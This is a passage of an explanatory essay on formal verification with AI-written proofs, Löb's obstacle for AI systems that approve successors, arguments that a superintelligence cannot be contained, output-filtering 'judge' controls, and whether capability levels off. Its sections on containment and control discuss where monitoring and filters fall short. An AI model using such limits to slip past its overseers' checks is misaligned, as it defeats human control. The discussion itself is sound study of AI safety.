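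AI has since made such proofs much cheaper. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs about 123 open-source libraries, which Claude wrote in a project with the company Theorem. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). It started from 239 existing fuzz tests, which feed a library random data to see if it crashes. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe the steps:

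1. Engineers compile the library and a test into one program, with added checks that turn invalid uses of memory into crashes.
2. Software generates the theorem that this program ends normally for every input smaller than 64 megabytes.
3. Claude writes a proof, and a proof checker called Rocq verifies it. If Claude finds a bug, it repairs the library and proves the theorem for the repaired version.

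There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, so no amount of testing could replace the proof. Claude also found hundreds of bugs, some of which appear only when the input is tens of megabytes long. A typical proof has about 600,000 lines, and the total is 180 million (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). These line counts don't measure progress since seL4, because proofs about machine code include far more detail, and "never crashes" is a much weaker claim than "does exactly what the specification requires".

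The proofs assume that Rocq is correct and that a mathematical model accurately describes the computer. The model covers RISC-V processors running one thread under Linux. But most people run these libraries on other processors and with a different standard C library, as Anthropic acknowledges in a passage quoted in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026). Leip's team proved a result about a program on the more common x86 processors, but had to assume one specific processor model and no interference from outside the program.

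In *AlphaProof Code*, Google researchers Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) report AI-written proofs about the library behind the messaging app Signal. The proofs go well beyond the absence of crashes and show that the library's machine code provides security properties such as authentication. The 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that people have to trust. A proof that messages stay secret must also assume that attackers can't break the underlying ciphers. A discovery like the attack on SIKE could make that assumption false, even though every line of the proof would still be correct.

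Bugs can also remain in the software around the part that a proof covers. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes testing a verified version of the compression program zlib. The testing found a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs.

Lim and colleagues show how a library can be unsafe even though the proof about its test is correct. In their example, a library limits each read to the total size of a file, not to the number of bytes left. If a program requests 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte file, the second read runs 16 bytes past the end. The fuzz test reads only once, so it never crashes. In 29 of the verified libraries, the tests used an average of 22% of the available functions. The researchers wrote broader tests that use 89% and allow the functions to be called in any legal order. These tests do not have proofs yet, and the proofs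 will be harder to write because they must cover sequences of calls of any length.

### Checkers that certify themselves

Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if an AI writes nonsense, because a small proof checker, "itself verified", will reject any invalid proof. But verifying a checker always requires assuming something. If a checker could prove that every statement it accepts is true, it could also prove that it never accepts 0 = 1. It would then have proved its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out for any consistent checker that can handle ordinary arithmetic. Such a proof would be poor evidence anyway, since an inconsistent checker can prove anything, including that it is sound.

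In *Towards Self-Verification of HOL Light*, John Harrison (2006) showed how close a proof checker can come to verifying itself. HOL Light is a proof checker whose core has only about 400 lines of code, and Harrison used it to verify a detailed model of that core. However, the logic used for the proof had to be stronger than the logic being verified. With its usual axioms, HOL Light could prove the soundness of a version without the axiom that an infinite set exists. To prove the soundness of the full logic, Harrison had to add an axiom that a much larger set exists. Such proofs can catch programming mistakes in the core, but someone who doubts the logic has even more reason to doubt the stronger logic used to verify it.

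*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcelo Herreshoff, 2013) describes a related problem. Suppose an AI system acts only when it can prove, in a theory T, that the action is safe, and suppose it can build a successor that follows the same rule. To approve the successor without knowing every action it will take, the system needs to prove in T that any action T proves safe is in fact safe.

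A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 prevents this. If T proves "if A has a proof in T, then A is true", then T proves A. The proof starts by adding the axiom "A is false" to T. The enlarged theory proves that A has no proof in T. But A has no proof in T exactly when the enlarged theory is consistent, so the enlarged theory proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it must be inconsistent. "A is false" therefore contradicts T, so T proves A.

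If the system could prove that the proofs of a successor using the same theory are trustworthy, it could prove that every action is safe, including poisoning a reservoir. It can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory, but this can't go on forever. Suppose T₁ is T₀ plus axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, and so on. A system that uses T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉₉, but after a hundred replacements the successor uses T₀, and the series contains no weaker theory. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff proposed only partial solutions.

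The obstacle affects blanket trust in a successor, but a successor can still submit each proof to the original checker. Rocq checks each of Claude's proofs this way, and the check doesn't depend on trusting Claude. People can also replace the checker with a faster one for the same logic. They only have to prove that the new checker accepts nothing the old one would reject, which doesn't require proving that the logic is sound.

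### Can anyone contain a superintelligence?

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) applies the halting problem to a machine far more intelligent than any human. The paper defines such a machine as containable if some control method would stop it from acting when it was going to harm people and let it act otherwise. The control method would have to predict whether any given program, with any given input, will cause harm.

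To show that no algorithm can always predict whether a program will do harm, they describe a program that runs some computation and then carries out an explicitly harmful instruction. This program does harm exactly when the computation halts, so an algorithm that could always predict the harm could also solve the halting problem. They assume that a superintelligence could run any program and that its input could include any program, and conclude that nobody could contain it.

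The mathematics is correct, but the definition of containment is very demanding because it requires the control method to allow every harmless action. The theorem doesn't cover a method that spends up to an hour trying to prove an action safe and blocks the action if it fails. In the paper's example, a guard could also wait for the harmful instruction and block it, without predicting whether the program would reach it. Real harm is harder to block because it seldom comes as one clearly labeled instruction.

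Alfonseca and colleagues considered formal verification too limited. They thought it worked only for very restricted programs and inputs, such as those in train scheduling, whereas a superintelligence would take in the state of the whole world. The 2026 proofs cover much more varied software than they had in mind, but proving that a program never crashes is far easier than proving that it never harms anyone.

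Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept that no algorithm can judge every AI system (*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, 2025). They propose building systems only from parts with proven properties, and requiring every system to halt after a limited number of steps. An ordinary neural network already halts when it processes one input, because it performs a fixed number of simple operations such as addition and multiplication. If the input has L bits, a computer could in principle check all 2ᴸ possible inputs, but a thousand-character prompt has about 8,000 bits, which gives far too many inputs to check.

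Their more practical suggestion is a filter. A second program, the judge, examines each output, and the system replaces any that the judge rejects with a harmless one approved in advance. As long as the network and the judge both halt, the system never releases an output that the judge would reject. This guarantee is easy to prove without understanding the network, but it is only as good as the judge, and Melo and colleagues leave the judge's design to others.

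Halting ensures that the filter always has an output to judge, but it doesn't make a system safe. A program can launch a missile and then halt. Nor is halting necessary for safety, since a thermostat can run safely for decades. Harm can also come from a series of outputs that each look harmless, so judging an output may require a record of what the system has already done.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses Gödel's theorem to argue that some AI systems would be safe even though a given theory couldn't prove them safe. That would matter if people had to use one of those systems. If they can choose, they can build a different system that has a proof of safety. That system might be less capable, but neither Rice's theorem nor Gödel's shows that it must be.

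### Stating what "safe" means

Even a machine that solved the halting problem could answer only precise questions. If a program instructs a universal constructor to make a certain molecule, a proof could show that the program makes exactly that molecule and then stops. But whether the molecule is poisonous depends on the human body, which the program's text does not describe.

Ordinary software has a milder version of this problem. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) concerns bugs that make a program break the implicit rules for how it should work. These bugs often don't cause crashes, so automated tools tend to miss them. For example, a shop's website might let customers use a discount code twice without ever crashing. Somebody has to write down the rule that each code works only once before anyone can prove that the site follows it.

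AI can help write such rules, but it makes mistakes that a proof checker can't detect. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company works on verification, give an example in which a program had to translate into Lean the false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The program added the condition that x is a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the translated statement was true only because it applied to nothing. In another study they cite, 89.5% of an AI agent's translations of graduate-level mathematics were valid Lean, but only 60.5% had the right meaning.

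"Harms nobody" is much less precise than a mathematical statement, and people disagree about what counts as harm. This imprecision is a bigger practical obstacle than undecidability, because engineers can avoid undecidable cases by choosing programs they can analyze, but they still have to decide what they want a program to do.

### A fixed stock of software and a growing one

A civilization could probably certify a fixed stock of software for properties that it can state precisely. It would have to repair the unsafe programs and rewrite any whose safety it couldn't prove. The Linux kernel has about 40 million lines of source code, so verifying it by hand at seL4's rate would take about 90,000 person-years, and probably more because larger programs have more interacting parts. The AI-written proofs suggest that the labor required is falling quickly. But the certificates would no longer be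 valid if the hardware changed or someone broke a cipher that they relied on.

Certification remains possible however much software is written. If every new program must come with a proof, one fixed checker can approve new programs forever. Melo and colleagues note that even a finite set of proven parts can yield infinitely many systems with the desired property. A civilization that relied on such a checker would lose the use of some safe programs that the checker couldn't approve. It could recover some of them by finding better proofs or adopting new axioms, but Rice's theorem guarantees that this work would never be complete.

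New kinds of capability make certifying software harder than new programs do. A rule written before anyone could design a virus on a computer might not prohibit doing so, and a program could satisfy the rule while creating one. If new kinds of capability eventually ran out, people might be able to finish the list of dangers that certified software must avoid. Otherwise, they would have to keep revising the list and checking old programs against it.

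Certification also doesn't stop people from running uncertified programs. A universal constructor could have a built-in checker that rejected any program without a valid proof of safety. But its owners would have to define "safe" so that no approved program could build another constructor that lacked the checker.

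## Whether capability levels off for fixed goals while knowledge grows

People could finish a list of dangers only if discoveries eventually stopped adding much to what anyone can do. For a single goal with a best possible score, discoveries must eventually stop adding much to how well anyone can achieve it.

Call the best possible score M, and let sₙ be the best score that anyone has reached after n discoveries. People can go back to an old method if a new one turns out worse, so the record never falls. It never passes M either:

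s₀ ≤ s₁ ≤ s₂ ≤ … ≤ M.

The improvements after the nth discovery therefore add up to at most M − sₙ, even if they never stop. Large improvements eventually stop, because at most (M − s₀)/g of them can be g or larger. If a vaccine protects 40% of people, at most six later discoveries can each raise that figure by at least ten percentage points.

The saturation described earlier is one example. If an operation kills 64 patients in every 1,000 and each discovery prevents half of the remaining deaths, the first discovery saves 32 patients in 1,000, but all the discoveries after the sixth combined save at most one more.

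The argument limits the total improvement still possible but not its timing, so large improvements can come after small ones. A record could stay at 10% for a thousand years and then jump to 90%.

A small gain on one score can also matter a great deal for another. Suppose a machine has 1,000 parts that must all work. If each part works 99% of the time, independently of the others, the machine works 0.004% of the time. If each part works 99.9% of the time, the machine works 37% of the time, and at 99.99% it works 90% of the time. Improving each part by less than one percentage point turns a machine that almost never works into one that usually does. After that, the machine's own score can rise by only about 10 more percentage points.

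### Finite but never exhausted

A goal can have a best possible score even if nobody could ever try all the ways of pursuing it. Consider a device with eight input bits, eight output bits, no memory and no randomness. It can respond to each of its 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs with any of 256 outputs, so it can behave in 256²⁵⁶ = 2²⁰⁴⁸ ways, or about 3 × 10⁶¹⁶. If every atom in the observable universe had tested a billion of these behaviors a second since the Big Bang, they would have tested fewer than 10¹⁰⁷ in total.

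Improvement can end even when the supply of untried behaviors is practically endless. If the goal is to give the right output for as many inputs as possible, the score is a whole number from 0 to 256, so the record can rise at most 256 times. The best behavior is easy to find if we can test each input separately, because trying every output for every input takes only 65,536 tests. The search would be hopeless if the device opened a safe when all 256 outputs were right and did nothing otherwise. How long improvement lasts depends on how the goal rewards partial success, and we can learn little about it from the number of possible designs.

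### Hanson's limits to growth

Robin Hanson applies similar reasoning to the whole economy. His arithmetic appears in Overcoming Bias' *Limits To Growth*, a 2009 post on his blog. The world economy doubles about every 15 years. Ten thousand years at that rate would bring about 667 doublings and make the economy 10²⁰⁰ times as large. Our galaxy has about 10⁷⁰ atoms and holds most of the matter within a million light years. With about ten billion people today, each atom would have to support the equivalent of

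10¹⁰ × 10²⁰⁰ / 10⁷⁰ = 10¹⁴⁰

people at today's standard of living. Slower growth only postpones the problem. An economy that doubled once a century for a million years would need each atom to support 10²⁹⁵⁰ people.

A smaller population could instead be unimaginably well off. Hanson tests this idea by imagining someone at subsistence level who values income by its square root, so that four times the income is worth twice as much. This person can accept a standard of living 20 times higher, or roll 69 ten-sided dice and receive one 10¹⁴⁰ times higher if every die shows a 1. The safe option is worth √20, about 4.5. The gamble is worth 10⁻⁶⁹ × 10⁷⁰ = 10, so the person should roll the dice. Hanson thinks no experience could be good enough for a real human to want that gamble.

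His colleague Bryan Caplan replied on the economics website Econlib (2009). He imagined a universe with one inhabitant and one virtual reality machine, in which whatever the inhabitant thinks happens, and asked why we shouldn't call this person's standard of living infinitely higher than ours. Hanson answered with another gamble. If the machine's value were infinite, someone with an ordinary income should give up half of it for any chance of using the machine, however small.

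This answer works well for creatures with tastes like ours. But the arithmetic limits how fast total value can grow, and an economy that had stopped growing could still gain a new capability every century.

### Close substitutes

In a second exchange, on Econlib (2010), Caplan asked whether "useful" is more like "true" or more like "interesting". If it is more like "interesting", inventors might keep finding applications after scientists had finished their work, just as nobody expects artists to run out of interesting art.

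Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that our descendants will always find new stories, art and theorems, but he expects each to have "very close value substitutes in billions of previous discoveries". In a passage from *The Age of Em* that appears in Business Insider's *Futurist economist predicts permanent slowdown within one million years*, he says an effectively infinite space of designs will remain, but useful improvements will come astronomically more slowly.

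A simple model shows why capability for a fixed goal might level off while knowledge grows. Suppose each discovery has a random value, independent of the others, and people use only the best one. The nth discovery then has a 1/n chance of being the best so far, so the expected number of records among n discoveries is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. That gives about 21 records in the first billion discoveries and only about seven more by the trillionth.

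How much each record adds depends on how the values of discoveries are distributed. If values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the best of a billion discoveries is typically within about a billionth of the maximum. But if the chance that a discovery is worth more than v is 1/v², rare discoveries can be enormously valuable, and the typical record doubles every time the number of discoveries quadruples, without limit.

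Hanson's claim therefore depends on value having a ceiling. He argues that people evolved to prize rare, hard-to-find things because finding them showed ability, and that such ability has limits. He grants that someone might create beings with unlimited tastes but doubts that such beings would evolve in a competitive world.

Substitutes are also more common for some goals than for others. Someone with a billion good songs hardly needs another, but a patient with an incurable disease gains nothing from a billion cures for other diseases. Similarly, a new weapon may be no more powerful than the old ones and still be very useful to an attacker if existing defenses don't stop it.

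### Bostrom on whether interesting things run out

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom asks whether people who could do almost anything would eventually find nothing interesting left. A review on steve.blog (2024) quotes his forecast that objective interestingness will probably peak around the time people develop machine superintelligence. Depending on how fast that happens, it might stay very high for a decade or so, then sink far below even the stagnant periods of history. He reasons that people may already have discovered the most important things.

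Bostrom is less sure about art. As Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* explains, AI could make new works faster than anyone could enjoy them, but someone who lived for a billion years might exhaust even the possible ones. Bostrom suggests that people could then change what they find interesting and learn to appreciate finer differences. Some pleasures hardly depend on novelty. He imagines someone drinking their 162,330th cup of tea on their 200th birthday, and it may be as good as one from a century earlier. He compares life in such a world to a kaleidoscope, whose patterns keep changing although its rules stay fixed.

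The reviewer on steve.blog objects that ideas have no upper bound, because each new idea combines earlier ones and the number of combinations grows exponentially. Thirty ideas have more than a billion possible combinations, and adding one more doubles that number. This is correct as a count of designs, but Bostrom's forecast is about how much each new discovery matters. Bostrom allows that increasingly minor discoveries might continue, as the reviewer acknowledges.

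How interesting a discovery is is also a poor guide to how much capability it adds. A theorem can fascinate mathematicians for centuries without having any practical use, while a cheaper way to grow a dangerous virus might bore a biologist and still threaten millions of people. So even if life became as uneventful as Bostrom expects, people couldn't infer that no dangerous discoveries remained.

### Goals without a ceiling

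The argument from a best possible score doesn't apply to goals that have none. For such goals, even shrinking gains can add up without limit. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … eventually exceeds any number, although it takes 12,367 terms to pass 10 and about 10⁴³ to pass 100. Diminishing returns alone therefore don't show that capability levels off. One of Caplan's readers asked whether human satisfaction adds up like this or approaches a limit, and thought the answer was hard to know.

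The amount of matter a civilization controls may also have no limit, if space goes on forever. Hanson expects the economy to keep growing as people settle a larger region. But nothing travels faster than light, so the volume of that region can grow at most with the cube of time. After a million years of expansion, this gives a growth rate of about 0.0003% a year. This growth would bring more steel and more people, but it wouldn't necessarily let people do new kinds of things.

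Mathematics also has unbounded goals, such as determining as many busy beaver numbers as possible. In *At the Limits of Computability*, Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026) chose these numbers to test a Google DeepMind AI system because no single algorithm can find them all. A civilization could pursue this goal forever, but hardly any of the answers would be useful for anything else.

### Contests and arms races

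Competition can keep invention going even when every competitor's goal has a limit. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom describes two billionaires who each want the world's biggest yacht, and no amount of economic growth can satisfy both. If one has a 200-meter yacht and the other builds a 210-meter one, the first has to build again.

A contestant's score has a maximum, because the best possible result is certain victory. But the assumption that the record never falls doesn't hold in a contest, since a rival's improvement can lower the score. For example, the owner of the biggest yacht loses first place if someone else builds a bigger one, even though the first yacht hasn't changed. Each side's gains can therefore add up to infinity, as long as its losses do too.

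A small lead can decide a military contest. In a simple model that Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War, each army loses soldiers at a rate proportional to the number of enemies still fighting and to the effectiveness of the enemy's weapons. If two armies of 1,000 fight to the end and one has weapons that are 1% more effective, that army destroys the other and has about 100 soldiers left. Doubling the effectiveness of both sides' weapons doesn't change the result, because only the ratio matters. In a real battle, luck and terrain would often outweigh a 1% advantage, but the model shows how an improvement too small to matter in peacetime could still be worth an enormous effort.

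This is why arms races are the most important exception for security. Someone who falls slightly behind in medicine can copy the better treatment next year, but a state that falls behind in weapons may lose a war before it can catch up. Its rival is also looking for gaps in its defenses.

If both sides approach the same physical limit on a weapon, neither can keep much of a lead in its quality. Defenders can sometimes do even better, as Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, show with a model of software flaws. Suppose a system has N flaws, the attacker's effort is enough to find A of them, and the defender's is enough to find D. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it. If neither side's effort exceeds N, the expected number of useful flaws is

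A × (N − D) / N.

For a system with 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, this gives:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 70 | 21 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

Better search tools therefore help the attacker at first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe find a similar pattern for ground invasions, because a defender with enough troops can cover the whole front. They think it may also hold for defense against drone swarms, but probably not for missile defense.

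The flaw model assumes the two sides search independently and nobody adds new flaws. If both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better. But if developers write new code faster than defenders can check it, the defenders may never reach the bottom of the table. The defender's advantage also depends on people installing the repairs.

If the world moves from strong offense to strong defense, the period in between could be the worst. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. In this model, states fare best when defense has a large advantage and worst when offense has a moderate one. In the moderate case, they need expensive weapons to deter attacks, and the wars that still happen are large.

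### Goals that change

New knowledge can also give people new goals. Bostrom mentions the Land of Cockayne, a medieval peasant fantasy of endless food and rest. Many people now have full refrigerators and free weekends, and they want other things. Each new goal starts with its own gap between the current record and the best possible score, so progress can be fast again even if every earlier goal is nearly met.

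In his review of *Deep Utopia* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson criticizes Bostrom for imagining a distant future with values much like those of present-day Western academics. He notes that Bostrom says little about honor or having countless descendants, which mattered greatly to many earlier societies. If values keep changing that much, nobody today can list the goals that future technology will serve.

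A new goal doesn't always require new technology, however. Bostrom expects that once people have met their urgent needs, they will pay more attention to what he calls quiet values, such as honoring ancestors and keeping up traditions. A robot could perform a family's ritual, but that might defeat the ritual's purpose. And if people had Deutsch's universal constructor, many new material goals would require only a new program, though writing that program might require a discovery.

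Some goals hardly change. People have always wanted to avoid disease and violent death, so protection against them can level off even as fashions change. But an enemy with a new reason to attack can undo that protection, so changing goals are also a security problem.

### Why a plateau is hard to recognize

Even if a goal has a ceiling, people may be unable to tell when they have reached it. Suppose the goal is to find the shortest program that prints a given string. Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, describes a search that always succeeds in the end:

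1. Run every program up to the length of the string, plus a fixed allowance, for t steps.
2. Note the shortest one that has printed the string and stopped.
3. Increase t and repeat.

The record never gets worse, and after some finite time it is the best possible. But no general test can confirm that it is the best possible. With such a test, we could calculate the complexity of any string by searching until the record passed. The argument behind Chaitin's theorem rules this out, because if we could calculate complexity, a short program could find and print a string that no short program can print.

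If the record falls from 900,000 bits to 300,000 and then stays there for five centuries, some shorter programs will still be running, and one of them might print the string the next day. *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics* (2023) compares such a record to a scientific explanation, which nobody can prove final and a better one can overturn at any time. Vitányi adds that no computable rule can give, for every string, a waiting time after which the record is close to the best possible. Nor can we generally prove that a record is close to the best, because by Chaitin's theorem a formal theory can't show that any particular string's complexity is above a fixed bound.

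The same problem affects any design task in which the best design is the shortest program for a job. Practical programs have to finish within a time limit, which makes the question of whether a shorter one exists decidable but no easier in practice. If the limit is a billion steps, we could in principle run every shorter program for that long. For programs of up to 100 bits, at a billion steps a second, this would take nearly 10²³ years.

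People can sometimes prove that nothing better exists. For sorting, the lower bound on comparisons shows that no method can improve on the best known ones by more than a few percent. The fifth busy beaver number shows how long it can take to find such a proof. In 1983 a competition in Dortmund produced a five-state machine that ran for 134,467 steps before stopping. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found one that ran for 47,176,870, about 350 times as long. A year later Allen Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove their record to be the maximum.

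In 2024, an online group, most of whose members had no academic post, proved that the 35-year-old record could not be beaten. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) explain in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* that the group reduced about 17 trillion possible machines to 181,385,789 and used the proof checker Coq, since renamed Rocq, to prove whether each one stops. Thirteen machines needed individual proofs. One of them runs for more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps before it settles into a loop.

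According to Dos Santos and colleagues, nobody knew as of August 2026 whether 1,094 of the six-state machines ever stop. Their AI system found and proved exact arithmetical rules for 11 of these machines that nobody had analyzed before, but it did not determine whether any of the 11 stops.

### Declaring that no dangerous technology remains

The claim that no dangerous technology remains covers every design anyone could build, including those nobody has thought of. People can prove narrow claims of this kind. Shannon proved, for example, that no attack can recover a message encrypted with a one-time pad from the encrypted message alone. But whether a device could kill millions of people depends on bodies, cities and governments, which no theorem about programs covers.

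A long period without a dangerous discovery is weaker evidence of future safety than it may seem. Suppose a thousand years have passed without one, and the yearly chance of one is constant but unknown. If we start by treating every possible value of that chance as equally likely, Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession gives only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of a dangerous discovery in the next year, but about a 50% chance of at least one in the next thousand years. People could reasonably be more confident if they knew that researchers had searched widely and understood why nothing turned up. If researchers had stopped looking, the quiet period would be very weak evidence.

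A thorough search would itself be risky, because the searchers would have to discover a weapon to learn that it was possible. Even if they kept it secret, others could find it independently, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with the same kind of cryptographic weakness. Some defenses avoid this problem because they don't require a complete list of weapons. For instance, strict control of enriched uranium and plutonium makes it harder to build any bomb that needs them, even one nobody has thought of yet.
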